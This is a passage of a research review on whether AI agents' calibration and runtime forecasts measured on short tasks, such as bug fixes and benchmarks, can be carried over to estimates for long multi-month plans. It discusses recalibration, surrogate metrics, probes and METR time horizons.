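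Recovering from failed steps makes a plan more likely to succeed. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of success, testing catches 80% of failures, and the agent retries each detected failure once. The chance of completing a step rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 97.2%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 75%. But retries take time, so an agent that ignores recovery may be too pessimistic about whether the plan will succeed and too optimistic about how long it will take.

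Researchers can look for some of these effects within short tasks by measuring the error separately at each length, since an average can hide how the error changes with length, which matters for a long plan. Lin, Lan and colleagues found a similar problem in runs of up to 50 steps, where pooling the forecasts hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

### Comparing a plan's probability with its steps

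The company can run one check on the six-month plan itself without knowing the outcome. It has the agent divide the plan into steps that must all succeed. In a fresh session, it asks the agent for the probability that the whole plan succeeds. In further sessions, it asks for the probability of each step, assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded. It then multiplies the step probabilities and compares the product with the agent's estimate for the whole plan.

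The condition about earlier steps is essential. With it, the product should equal the probability of the whole plan however the steps depend on one another:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps).

In the coin example, the second step has either a 100% or a 0% chance once the first has succeeded, so multiplying the two steps' probabilities gives the correct 50% or 0% for the plan. The question should also count a step as successful if it fails at first and someone repairs it in time. Otherwise the agent could reasonably give the whole plan a higher probability than the product of its steps' probabilities.

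Suppose the agent gives each of ten steps a 95% chance and the whole plan 75%. The product of the step estimates is about 60%, and each step would need a chance of about 97% for the plan to reach 75%, so the estimates can't all be right. The company should repeat each question a few times before drawing this conclusion, because an agent may give different answers to the same question.

Agreement between the step and plan estimates would not prove that they are accurate. An agent that gives each of ten steps a 95% chance and the whole plan 60% is consistent, but if each step's true chance is 90%, the plan's is only 35%. The agent may also have multiplied the step estimates in its reasoning before giving the plan's probability, in which case the two figures aren't independent. Both figures can also leave out work that the agent didn't foresee. If the plan turns out to need fifteen steps, its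 chance is 46% even when every step has a 95% chance.

### Why recalibration fails when the base rate changes

Recalibration may not avoid these problems, even though it requires no theory of how plans fail, because the success rate behind each corrected probability depends partly on the tasks.

Let π be the base rate, and suppose the agent reports "75%" L times as often for tasks that succeed as for tasks that fail. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success after that report are

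π / (1 − π) × L.

Suppose the agent's report provides the same evidence on two sets of tasks, with L equal to 1.5. If 60% of tasks in the first set succeed, the report raises the odds of success from 1.5 to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. If only 5% succeed in the second set, it raises the odds from 0.053 to 0.079, or about 7%. A correction fitted on the first set would replace "75%" with 69%, which would be almost ten times too high for the second.

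If L had stayed the same and the company knew the new base rate, it could adjust the odds and keep the evidence from the report. But it doesn't know how often six-month plans like its own succeed, and length alone can change the base rate a lot. In the simple model, agents that complete 90% of single steps complete 35% of ten-step plans.

An unusually good result in the SWE-Bench Pro experiment shows how much of a correction can come from the base rate. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a standard form of recalibration, to GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished patches. It replaces a stated probability x with

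1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)),

where a and b are numbers fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Yet the AUROC was still only 0.58, because Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as b is positive.

The two results are compatible because forecasts can be well calibrated even if they barely separate successes from failures. Fitting a makes the average corrected forecast equal the success rate on the short tasks used for fitting, here 35%. When the reports barely separate successes from failures, b is small and every corrected forecast ends up close to that average. If the reports follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.58 would put about two thirds of the corrected forecasts between 28% and 42%. The average forecast automatically matches the success rate on the tasks used for fitting, and Kaddour and colleagues don't report whether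 they tested the fit on new tasks.

The correction would probably still work fairly well on other tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, but it would be arbitrary for a product plan. GPT's average report was 73%, so the correction would change a 75% rating for a plan to roughly 35%, only because GPT solved 35% of the repairs. If the company had fitted the correction on easier repairs, of which GPT solved 80%, and the reports were equally uninformative, the same plan's rating would change to roughly 80%.

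### Projecting time forecasts

Forecasts of running time allow a more direct projection, because the compression exponent describes how the error changes with length. For Fable 5.1, forecasts were 1.3 times too long on average, the median runtime was 13 minutes and the exponent was 0.89. If the fitted line passes through the average error at the median runtime, the ratio of forecast to actual time for a task of T minutes is

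1.3 × (T / 13)^(β − 1),

where β is the exponent. With β below 1, the ratio falls as tasks get longer, and at some length overestimates turn into underestimates. Setting the ratio to 1 gives that length as 13 × 1.3^(1/(1 − β)) minutes. The table shows the result for the measured exponent and for both ends of its 95% interval, along with how long the work would really take if Fable forecast six months.

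| Exponent | Length at which overestimates turn into underestimates | Actual duration when the forecast is six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 43 minutes | Nearly 6 years |
| 0.89 | 140 minutes | 15 months |
| 0.99 | Practically never | 5 months |

This illustration shouldn't be used to correct a schedule. It assumes that the median is the centre of the fit, which may not be quite right, and that six months means continuous running time. It also extends the line to work about 20,000 times longer than the median task. But it does show that an exponent measured quite precisely on short tasks can be compatible with either a small overestimate or a disastrous underestimate on a long plan. Individual forecasts would also scatter around the line, as they did on the short tasks.

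The interval leaves out another source of error. Each runtime comes from a single run, so a task may look long because the run was slow. The agent couldn't know that the run would be slow, so its forecast won't be longer to match. Similarly, a fast run makes a task look short without making its forecast shorter. As a result, forecasts seem to vary less with task length than they really do.

Zhao analyses the same problem for human task times. In the standard case, where the noise is independent of the true times and both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the measured slope equals the true slope multiplied by

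τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here τ² is the variance of the true log times across tasks and σ² is the variance added by noise. If noise made up 5% of the total variance in Fable's runtimes, the true exponent would be about 0.94 instead of 0.89, and the turning point would move from 140 minutes to about 14 hours. If noise made up 11%, the true exponent would be 1 and there would be no turning point. Running every task several times and averaging the log runtimes would reduce this bias. Noise in the forecasts is less of a problem because it widens the interval without flattening the slope.

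### Why short tasks may still be useful

Short tasks can show that an agent is a poor forecaster, even if a company can't use them to project its exact error on a long plan. If the agent's forecasts are no better than guesses on repairs, where it can read the code first, the company has little reason to rely on its forecasts for a plan with less evidence and more ways to fail.

A bad result can also be more informative than a good one. In an invented example, half of all forecasters are good at long plans, and 90% of the good ones pass a test on short tasks, as do 50% of the bad ones. A forecaster that fails the test has a 17% chance of being good at long plans, down from 50%, while one that passes has a 64% chance. A failure is more informative than a pass whenever nearly all good forecasters pass and many bad ones do too. This would not hold if many agents were poor at forecasting bug fixes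 but good at forecasting products, perhaps because they knew far more about markets than about code.

Short tasks could also help a company choose between forecasters. This only requires that the forecaster that does better on short tasks also does better on long ones, so the company doesn't need to know how large the errors will be on a long plan. In the simple model of compounding, this would be true if the agent with the smaller r on single steps still had the smaller r over the whole plan. But differences in how agents handle their own mistakes could reverse the ranking.

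Researchers can test whether the order of forecasters is stable by ranking the same ones on tasks of ten minutes, a few hours and several days. They would need more than a few forecasters, because three would come out in the same order at two lengths by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five. A stable order up to several days would be encouraging, but those tasks would still be much shorter than plans that take months.

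### What validation would require

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial would take years to show whether a treatment prolongs life. They often measure a surrogate outcome instead, an earlier result that stands in for the one they care about. *Evaluating Surrogate Marker Information using Censored Data* (2016) explains the criterion for a valid surrogate that the statistician Prentice proposed in 1989. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome.

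*Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (2022) describes two conditions that researchers check in practice. The treatment and the surrogate must be correlated, and once the surrogate is known, the treatment must provide no further information about the real outcome. For plan estimates, the treatment is the choice of forecaster, the surrogate is the forecaster's error on short tasks, and the real outcome is the forecaster's error on long plans.

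Forecasters clearly differ in their short-task errors, which meets the first condition. The second is much harder to meet. It requires that, among forecasters with the same short-task error, knowing which model made the forecast doesn't help predict the error on long plans. The condition fails if two models have identical scores on bug fixes but only one detects when a long job is likely to go wrong.

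A poor surrogate can even indicate the opposite of the long-term effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that increases short-term engagement but reduces long-term retention, known as the surrogate paradox. Claude Opus 5.5 comes close to this, since the same upward correction would have improved its forecasts for Kanke's small experiments but worsened those for the engineering jobs in OWE-Bench.

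Using several measures makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing. Athey and colleagues' surrogate index combines many early results into one prediction of the late outcome, using past cases where researchers observed both. An index for plan estimates could include the calibration error at several task lengths, the AUROC, the compression exponent and the difference between a plan's probability and the product of its steps' probabilities.

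*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. No unmeasured factor may influence both which treatment someone receives and the outcome. Randomly assigning plans to forecasters would ensure this. The early results must also satisfy Prentice's second condition. Finally, the early results must predict the late outcome in the same way in past and new cases. This last assumption may not hold for AI agents, because the relation between their errors on short tasks and on long plans could change before a six-month plan is complete.

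*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that if the relation is wrong, the index carries that error into the prediction. It also describes how to estimate and remove the systematic part of the error using cases with known long-term outcomes. A company could therefore combine hundreds of short tasks with a smaller number of completed plans. The short tasks would make the prediction more precise, but the company would need the completed plans to check it for bias.

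Collecting those plans would take a lot of work. With 20 plans per forecaster and a true success rate near 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 11 points, so only large differences between forecasters would be detectable. Twenty forecasters would need 400 plans, each with a definition of success fixed in advance. Day-long tasks would be easier to start with, because researchers could check within weeks whether errors on ten-minute tasks predict errors on work that takes a hundred times as long.

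## Tests of whether corrected confidence carries over to new tasks

A confidence correction learned on bug fixes has to work on new bug fixes before we can expect it to work on a six-month plan. Failure on new tasks of similar length would be strong evidence against using short tasks as a proxy, but success wouldn't show whether the correction works on longer ones. Researchers have tried to correct a model's confidence by showing it its past results, by training it on them, and by fitting a separate predictor to records of its runs.

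### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment put each model in the role of a software contractor who receives nine contract offers in a row, each for a Python task from BigCodeBench. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and received the result. Earlier offers, solutions and results stayed in view, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

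To control the difficulty, Barkan and colleagues first found 271 tasks that all their models solved and 193 that all of them failed. A sequence of nine contracts, each solvable or unsolvable, has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The experiment used each pattern once, with tasks drawn at random, so half of the contracts at every position were solvable. On average, accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per offer.

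The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became choosier and earned much more. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. But every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. Discrimination improved only slightly for most models and got worse for several of the smaller ones.

A model can earn more without getting better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, because its expected profit per offer is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts it accepts and the share of unsolvable ones it accepts. A model that accepts everything earns nothing on average. If it becomes more selective and accepts 90% of the solvable contracts and 60% of the unsolvable ones, it earns an average of 15 cents per offer. The models that did well mostly made better use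 of their existing ability to tell the two kinds of contract apart.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the decisions were roughly rational, given the probabilities the models stated. At each level of earnings, they looked for a cut-off above which the model accepted and below which it declined, and these cut-offs predicted nearly all decisions. At the cut-off p, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining:

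p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Here w is the agent's earnings so far and u(w) is their value to the agent. For every model, these values rose with earnings, as they should for an agent trying to earn money, and implied aversion to risk. On this account, the models acted consistently on their probabilities but made poor decisions because those probabilities were too high.

The consistent cut-offs are real evidence for this, though they are easier to find for a model that accepts almost everything. The rising values are not evidence, because the formula guarantees them. It can be rearranged as

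u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1)),

so each extra dollar has a positive value for any cut-off between 0% and 100%. The risk aversion may also have another explanation. With a cut-off of 80%, each extra dollar would be worth only a quarter as much as the one before, which is an extreme attitude to such small sums. A model that in effect treated its own "80%" as 50% would make the same choices without any aversion to risk.

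The small improvement in discrimination is discouraging because the task selection should have made discrimination easier. It excluded every task that some models solved and others failed, and those are probably the hardest to judge. The models also never learned whether they could have completed the contracts they declined. A model that declined contracts it would have failed would have seen more successes than failures, which may explain some of the remaining overconfidence. A company would create the same problem if it gave an agent results only for the plans the company had approved.

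### Training an agent on its own outcomes

Nine results in a prompt are few, and they don't change the model itself. Hathidara used many more to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to report better probabilities. The training was a form of reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to make some outputs more likely than others.

1. At every step, the agent writes an action and a confidence tag, which contains a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole attempt will succeed.
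2. The agent makes six attempts at the same task. The outcome of each attempt, 1 or 0, becomes the label for all of its steps.
3. Each step earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability and Y is the outcome. Smaller rewards encourage correctly written tags and discourage the agent from settling on one extreme number.
4. The training compares each attempt's outcome and each step's reward with the average for the group of six. It makes better-than-average outputs more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

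The reward in the third step is 1 minus that forecast's Brier score, so the agent's expected reward is highest when it states the correct probability.

The main test took place in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Hathidara trained four versions of the agent, with slightly different rewards, on 45 tasks and tested them on 128 others. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to about 0.05. The agents still completed about 20% of their attempts.

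The correction carried over to unseen household tasks, but Hathidara points out that much of it consisted of learning the base rate. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The agents' average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5% would also have a Brier score of about 0.05. In the first three steps of each attempt, where about 20% of steps belonged to successful attempts, a constant forecast of 20% would score 0.16. The trained agents scored between 0.14 and 0.16, so their estimates were slightly more accurate than the base rate alone.

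### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Confidence can be higher in successful attempts because the task is easy, because of how far the attempt has got, or because this attempt is going well. Hathidara separated these causes by changing which steps the AUROC compares.

| Steps compared | AUROC before training | AUROC after training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
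| All attempts, first step only | 0.56 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Different tasks, using each task's average confidence over the first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Attempts at the same task, first step only | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.60 |

The table leaves out later steps because the step number alone predicts success too well there. An attempt still running at step 25 has probably gone wrong. Over whole attempts, a rule that rates earlier steps above later ones had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent's confidence. In the first three steps, the rule did no better than chance.

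Training mainly helped the agent recognise hard tasks sooner. On 64 tasks with randomness switched off, the untrained agent gave every task exactly 50% at the first step, while the trained agents could already rank tasks before the simulation had responded to any action. This encouraging result on unseen tasks is the closest the experiment comes to a plan estimate. The practical gain was uneven. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% without training to between 56% and 66% with it. But when Hathidara kept only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate was about 36% with or without training.

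The agents did not become detectably better at telling which attempt at a given task would succeed. Only 20 of the 128 tasks had both successes and failures before training, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

Those numbers also help explain why hard tasks are easier to recognise than failing attempts. The untrained agent failed every attempt at 90 tasks and completed every attempt at 18, so the outcome depended largely on the task. Signs of difficulty may be visible in the task's description from the start, whereas two attempts at the same task differ only in choices and luck, most of which come after the first step. The training also favours recognising hard tasks. When all six attempts at a task fail, it lowers the agent's confidence from the first step onwards, which teaches the agent about the task but can't teach it to distinguish failing attempts from successful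 ones.

A pooled AUROC is a poor measure of how well a method identifies which attempts at a given task fail, since more than 99.9% of the comparisons in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data were between different tasks. On one benchmark covering 17 models, they predicted each run's outcome from the same model's other attempts at the same task, with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the run's full log raised this only to 0.92 and left the Brier score unchanged.

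A company has no earlier attempts at its own six-month plan, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' results for unseen repair tasks are closer to its situation. On those tasks, a statistical model that used only the problem report and the codebase's name had an AUROC of about 0.6.

In Hathidara's second experiment, the agent went through the live training again in TextWorld, a text-adventure environment. Hathidara describes this as transfer, but the result shows only that the method can be used in a second environment. Testing whether confidence learned on ALFWorld's household tasks carries over to text adventures would require running the ALFWorld agent in TextWorld without retraining.

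Even as a repetition, the TextWorld result is hard to interpret. On tasks shared by both agents, training improved the comparison of attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps, and the interval excluded zero. But the average AUROC across all such tasks rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, and an agent trained only to write the tag correctly reached 0.52, so Hathidara doesn't credit the gain to the calibration reward. A third live experiment, on the simulated shop WebShop, was inconclusive because the agents succeeded less than 2% of the time.

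### Corrections fitted to finished runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tested transfer to new tasks without retraining. Their method uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words during a run, instead of asking the agent how likely it is to succeed. It summarises these probabilities in 48 features, such as how they changed between steps, how much they varied within a step and what they were at the first and last steps. A simple statistical model turns the features into a chance of success.

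Zhang and colleagues applied the method to eight benchmarks, ranging from factual questions to GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require planning and tools. In six tests, they fitted the statistical model on one benchmark and used it unchanged on another. The table compares the results with those of a model fitted on the second benchmark.

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE after transfer | ECE when fitted directly | AUROC after transfer | AUROC when fitted directly |
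|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams) | MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
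| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Four of the transfers worked well, and two failed badly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the transferred model sorted successes from failures as well as the directly fitted one, but its probabilities were far off, with an error of 0.50. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in how agents reason on the two benchmarks. A change in the base rate would be a simpler explanation. The directly fitted model's Brier score of 0.09 implies that only about 10% of the runs succeeded, and the error of 0.50 then suggests that the transferred forecasts averaged about 60%. Forecasting 60% for every run would give a Brier score of 0.34, close to the transferred model's actual 0.35.

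On GPQA the AUROC fell as well, so correcting the base rate there would not have been enough.

It would have been hard to predict which transfers would work. MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam both consist of difficult academic questions, but the correction carried over from MMLU-Pro much better to StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, than to Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because MMLU-Pro and StrategyQA both have short answers, an explanation they could reach only after seeing the results.

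Fitting the correction on more kinds of task helped. When Zhang and colleagues fitted it on seven benchmarks combined and tested it on GAIA, the calibration error was 0.12, compared with about 0.26 after fitting on a single benchmark and 0.14 after fitting on GAIA itself. However, the correction fitted on GAIA had the better AUROC (0.69 against 0.65) and the better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245). Always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the general correction's estimates were reasonable on average but gave little information about individual tasks.

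The method requires a completed run, so it can't be applied to a plan that nobody has started. The features from the first and last steps were often the most useful, and those from the last step are available only after the work is over. The bug-finding prompt has the same limitation because it needs a finished patch to inspect.

### Predictors that read internal activations

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They are available once the model has read a task, so a predictor could use them to forecast the outcome before work begins. The usual predictor is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to past outcomes.

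Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on activations recorded after a model had read a question and before it wrote anything. One set of mathematics problems came with difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results, so the researchers could train one probe to predict how hard people found each problem and another to predict how often the model solved it.

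The probes predicted how hard people find the problems much more accurately, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. But the probe trained on the model's results better predicted which problems the model would fail. The activations therefore contain some information about the model itself, beyond what people generally find hard. This supports Kadavath and colleagues' evidence of limited self-knowledge.

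For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between human difficulty and the probe's estimate of model difficulty fell from about 0.65 with little reasoning to about 0.45 with a lot. The model wrote longer answers to problems that people found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long chain of reasoning is a poor sign that it will fail.

Longer reasoning also made success harder to forecast. Across three sets of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model's remaining mistakes depended more on how the reasoning happened to go, which can't be predicted from the activations beforehand. But a more flexible probe still reached 0.76, so this can't explain the whole drop. If the pattern holds for larger models, simple probes would work worst for the agents companies are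 most likely to use for long plans.

Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted and tested their probes on the same kinds of problem and did not test whether a probe fitted on mathematics works on code.

Other probes read the activations while an agent is working. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that probes could predict the outcome of a coding agent's edits up to 25 steps ahead. This could come from planning inside the model, or partly from recognising which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs from the same project, with ten attempts at each of 500 repairs, to test whether activations reveal which attempt at a task will succeed. Activations from early in the run revealed very little about this.

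*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared two predictors based on model activations with Zhang and colleagues' 48 features. Three small coding models worked on command-line, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. One predictor averages the activations at the end of each action, and the other measures how the activations change during the run. In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of the two had the best AUROC and the best Brier score. For the largest model on database tasks, the AUROC was 0.84, against 0.74 for Zhang and colleagues' features.

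Mammen and colleagues tested each predictor on tasks it had not seen during fitting, so the results carried over to new tasks. But they fitted a separate predictor for each model and type of task, and each predictor used the whole run. To use these predictors, a company would also need access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models don't usually provide.

### Transfer before the work and across length

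The evidence for transfer is strongest for new tasks of the same type. Hathidara's agents kept most of their improved calibration on unseen household tasks, and the activation predictors worked on unseen questions and coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues applied a correction fitted on one type of task to another, with mixed results, but only for runs that had already finished. None of these experiments took a correction for forecasts made before the work and applied it unchanged to a different type of task. A company would be doing this if it used results from bug fixes to correct the estimates in a product plan.

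None of these studies tested whether corrected confidence carries over to tasks of a different length either. Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks probably differ in how long their runs take, but they also differ in subject, answer format and success rate, so the results can't isolate the effect of length. Hathidara limited every attempt to 30 steps, and Mammen and colleagues limited every run to ten turns.

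A direct test would vary the length of one kind of task and change as little else as possible. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) used such tasks, and on one set the success rate of GPT-5 models fell from 93% to 7% over four lengths. Researchers could fit a correction at the shortest length and apply it unchanged at the other three. If the correction did little more than move forecasts to the success rate at the shortest length, they would be about 86 percentage points too high at the longest. The AUROC at each length would show whether the forecasts still separated the tasks the agent completed from those it failed.

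## Measurements of agents on longer tasks

An overconfidence gap is the difference between predicted and actual success rates, and both rates can change as tasks get longer. A company that measured the gap on bug fixes needs to know how each rate changes to estimate the gap for a six-month plan. Researchers have measured actual success on tasks that take people from a few seconds to several weeks, but most experiments on predicted success cover a much narrower range of task lengths.

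### Actual success at different lengths

The best-known measurements of actual success come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, where Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in 2025. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* breaks the method into three steps.

1. Human experts do a set of tasks, and researchers record how long each one takes them.
2. The researchers estimate how a model's chance of success depends on the human time.
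3. They find the length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. This length is the model's time horizon.

The second step fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. If t is the human time, h the time horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), the original tests covered 170 tasks and 13 models, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

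Horizons this long are hard to measure because researchers can only locate the curve if the model fails some of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Even after METR enlarged its collection in January, it had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). The resulting interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

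The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The trend is therefore much more certain than any one model's horizon, but a company choosing an agent for a particular plan needs to know the horizon.

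The shape of the curve matters even more for a long plan. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. METR counts a month of human work as 167 hours, so six months is about 1,000 hours. A logistic curve through the two horizons gives Opus 4.6 a 10% chance of completing a six-month task, while the curve Ord used, through the same points, gives it about 1%. The actual success rate is therefore uncertain, regardless of what the agent predicts.

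### Which long tasks agents can already run

A forecast can be tested on any task that an agent can attempt and a program can score, including tasks the agent will probably fail. Running time and cost therefore limit these tests, rather than the agent's time horizon. Agents often work much faster than people, which shortens the running time.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, in which models rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. On one of the largest tasks, a single run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

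At the price of the gotree run, a hundred runs would cost about $25,000 and could finish within a day if run in parallel. Researchers can therefore already check forecasts for work that would take a person weeks, but they mainly lack suitable tasks. A hundred runs on 25 programs would include many repeats, and no model has solved any of the largest programs. If every attempt fails, researchers can't calculate an AUROC, and they learn only one thing about calibration, that any forecast above zero was too high.

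The definition of success also matters more on tasks of this size. Models that failed to rebuild a program completely still typically passed at least 90% of its tests. An agent that forecasts an 80% chance of success could look badly overconfident if success means passing every test, but fairly well calibrated if it means passing 90% of them.

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon will grow from 27 hours to 1,000 hours in about 19 months, by the middle of 2028. Agents would then complete about half of the checkable tasks that take a person six months, which is a good mix of successes and failures for testing forecasts. But part of the six months in a product plan is spent waiting. A faster agent can shorten the programming, but not the wait for customers to decide whether to renew a subscription. Researchers will be able to run plans that are mostly software work as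 experiments long before they can run plans that depend on waiting for other people.

### The same kind of task at four lengths

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* instead lengthens tasks of the same kind by adding subtasks. In one set, a model controls two simulated robot arms that can move three coloured cubes. It has the cubes' positions and can move an arm, open or close a gripper, or return both arms to their starting position. It has to write the whole plan before the simulation carries it out.

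The table shows the success rates. The last column compares the GPT-5 models' results with a hypothetical forecast that gives every task an 80% chance of success.

| Task length | GPT-5 models | Claude 4 models | Gap for a constant forecast of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% | −13 points |
| Second | 41% | 26% | +39 points |
| Third | 26% | 11% | +54 points |
| Longest | 7% | 4% | +73 points |

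The forecaster is 13 points underconfident on the shortest tasks and 73 points overconfident on the longest, although it does the same thing every time. A company that had tested it only on the shortest tasks would raise its forecasts, which would make the error on the long ones worse. The average gap over all four lengths is 38 points, which is close to the gap for the second length only.

The percentages for the GPT-5 models match 25, 11, 7 and 2 successes in 27 attempts, probably three attempts at each of nine tasks. With so few attempts, the middle two values are quite uncertain, but chance can't explain the drop from 25 successes to 2. The drop may be steeper than it would be for a working agent, because the model couldn't see the result of one move before choosing the next and couldn't correct mistakes.

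Agents could react to results on the paper's web and operating-system tasks, but their success still fell sharply as the tasks got longer. Some of the initial fall may have occurred because the researchers kept only those of these tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. The starting rate of 100% therefore includes some lucky successes that wouldn't all recur. Success dropped sharply after very few added subtasks on the web but later in operating systems and databases, so a length correction learned on database tasks would set in too late for web tasks.

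### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

If the risk of failure stays constant during a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success, but success declines more slowly than this across collections of varied tasks. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Under constant risk, the success rate on the longer tasks would be only 21%. Opus 4.6's two horizons show a similar pattern. Given its 50% horizon of 14.5 hours, its 80% horizon would be 4.7 hours under constant risk, but it is one hour.

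When researchers lengthen one kind of task, the success rate falls faster than it would if the risk of failure per unit of work were constant. In the robot tests, it fell from 93% to 7%. With constant risk, the longest tasks would need to contain about 34 times as much work as the shortest to produce that drop, but the researchers added only a few subtasks.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot*, tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task with 2 to 32 steps and concluded that success follows a "geometric law". This is the constant-risk formula, in which the success rate is r^H, where r is the reliability per step and H is the number of steps. It fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But fitting better than two other simple curves doesn't show that the formula is right, and Mittal's own data don't support constant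 risk. On long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

In the most agent-like of the four tasks, the model had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each point to find the next. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time on chains of two steps. The table shows the three models that did best at eight steps. The last column gives the square of the eight-step success rate, which is the rate we would expect at sixteen steps if the risk of failure at each step were constant.

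| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Constant-risk prediction for 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 44% |

Each percentage seems to come from only 15 attempts, but all three models did worse at sixteen steps than a constant risk per step would predict, by about 18 to 62 percentage points. These are older models, and newer ones would probably cope with longer chains. Still, testing these models at four steps would have given no warning of their results at sixteen.

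Mittal's projections for longer work are also unreliable. They give a 42% chance of success on tasks of eight steps, based on an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. The 42% figure would make sense if Mittal calculated r^H separately for each model and task and then averaged the results, since the easiest combinations would raise the average.

The same kind of mixing, which Ord had pointed out, can explain why risk seems to fall across varied collections of tasks but stays constant or rises within single kinds of task. A company's plan may behave more like a single task that keeps getting longer, although real agents can often check and repair their work in ways that these experiments didn't allow.

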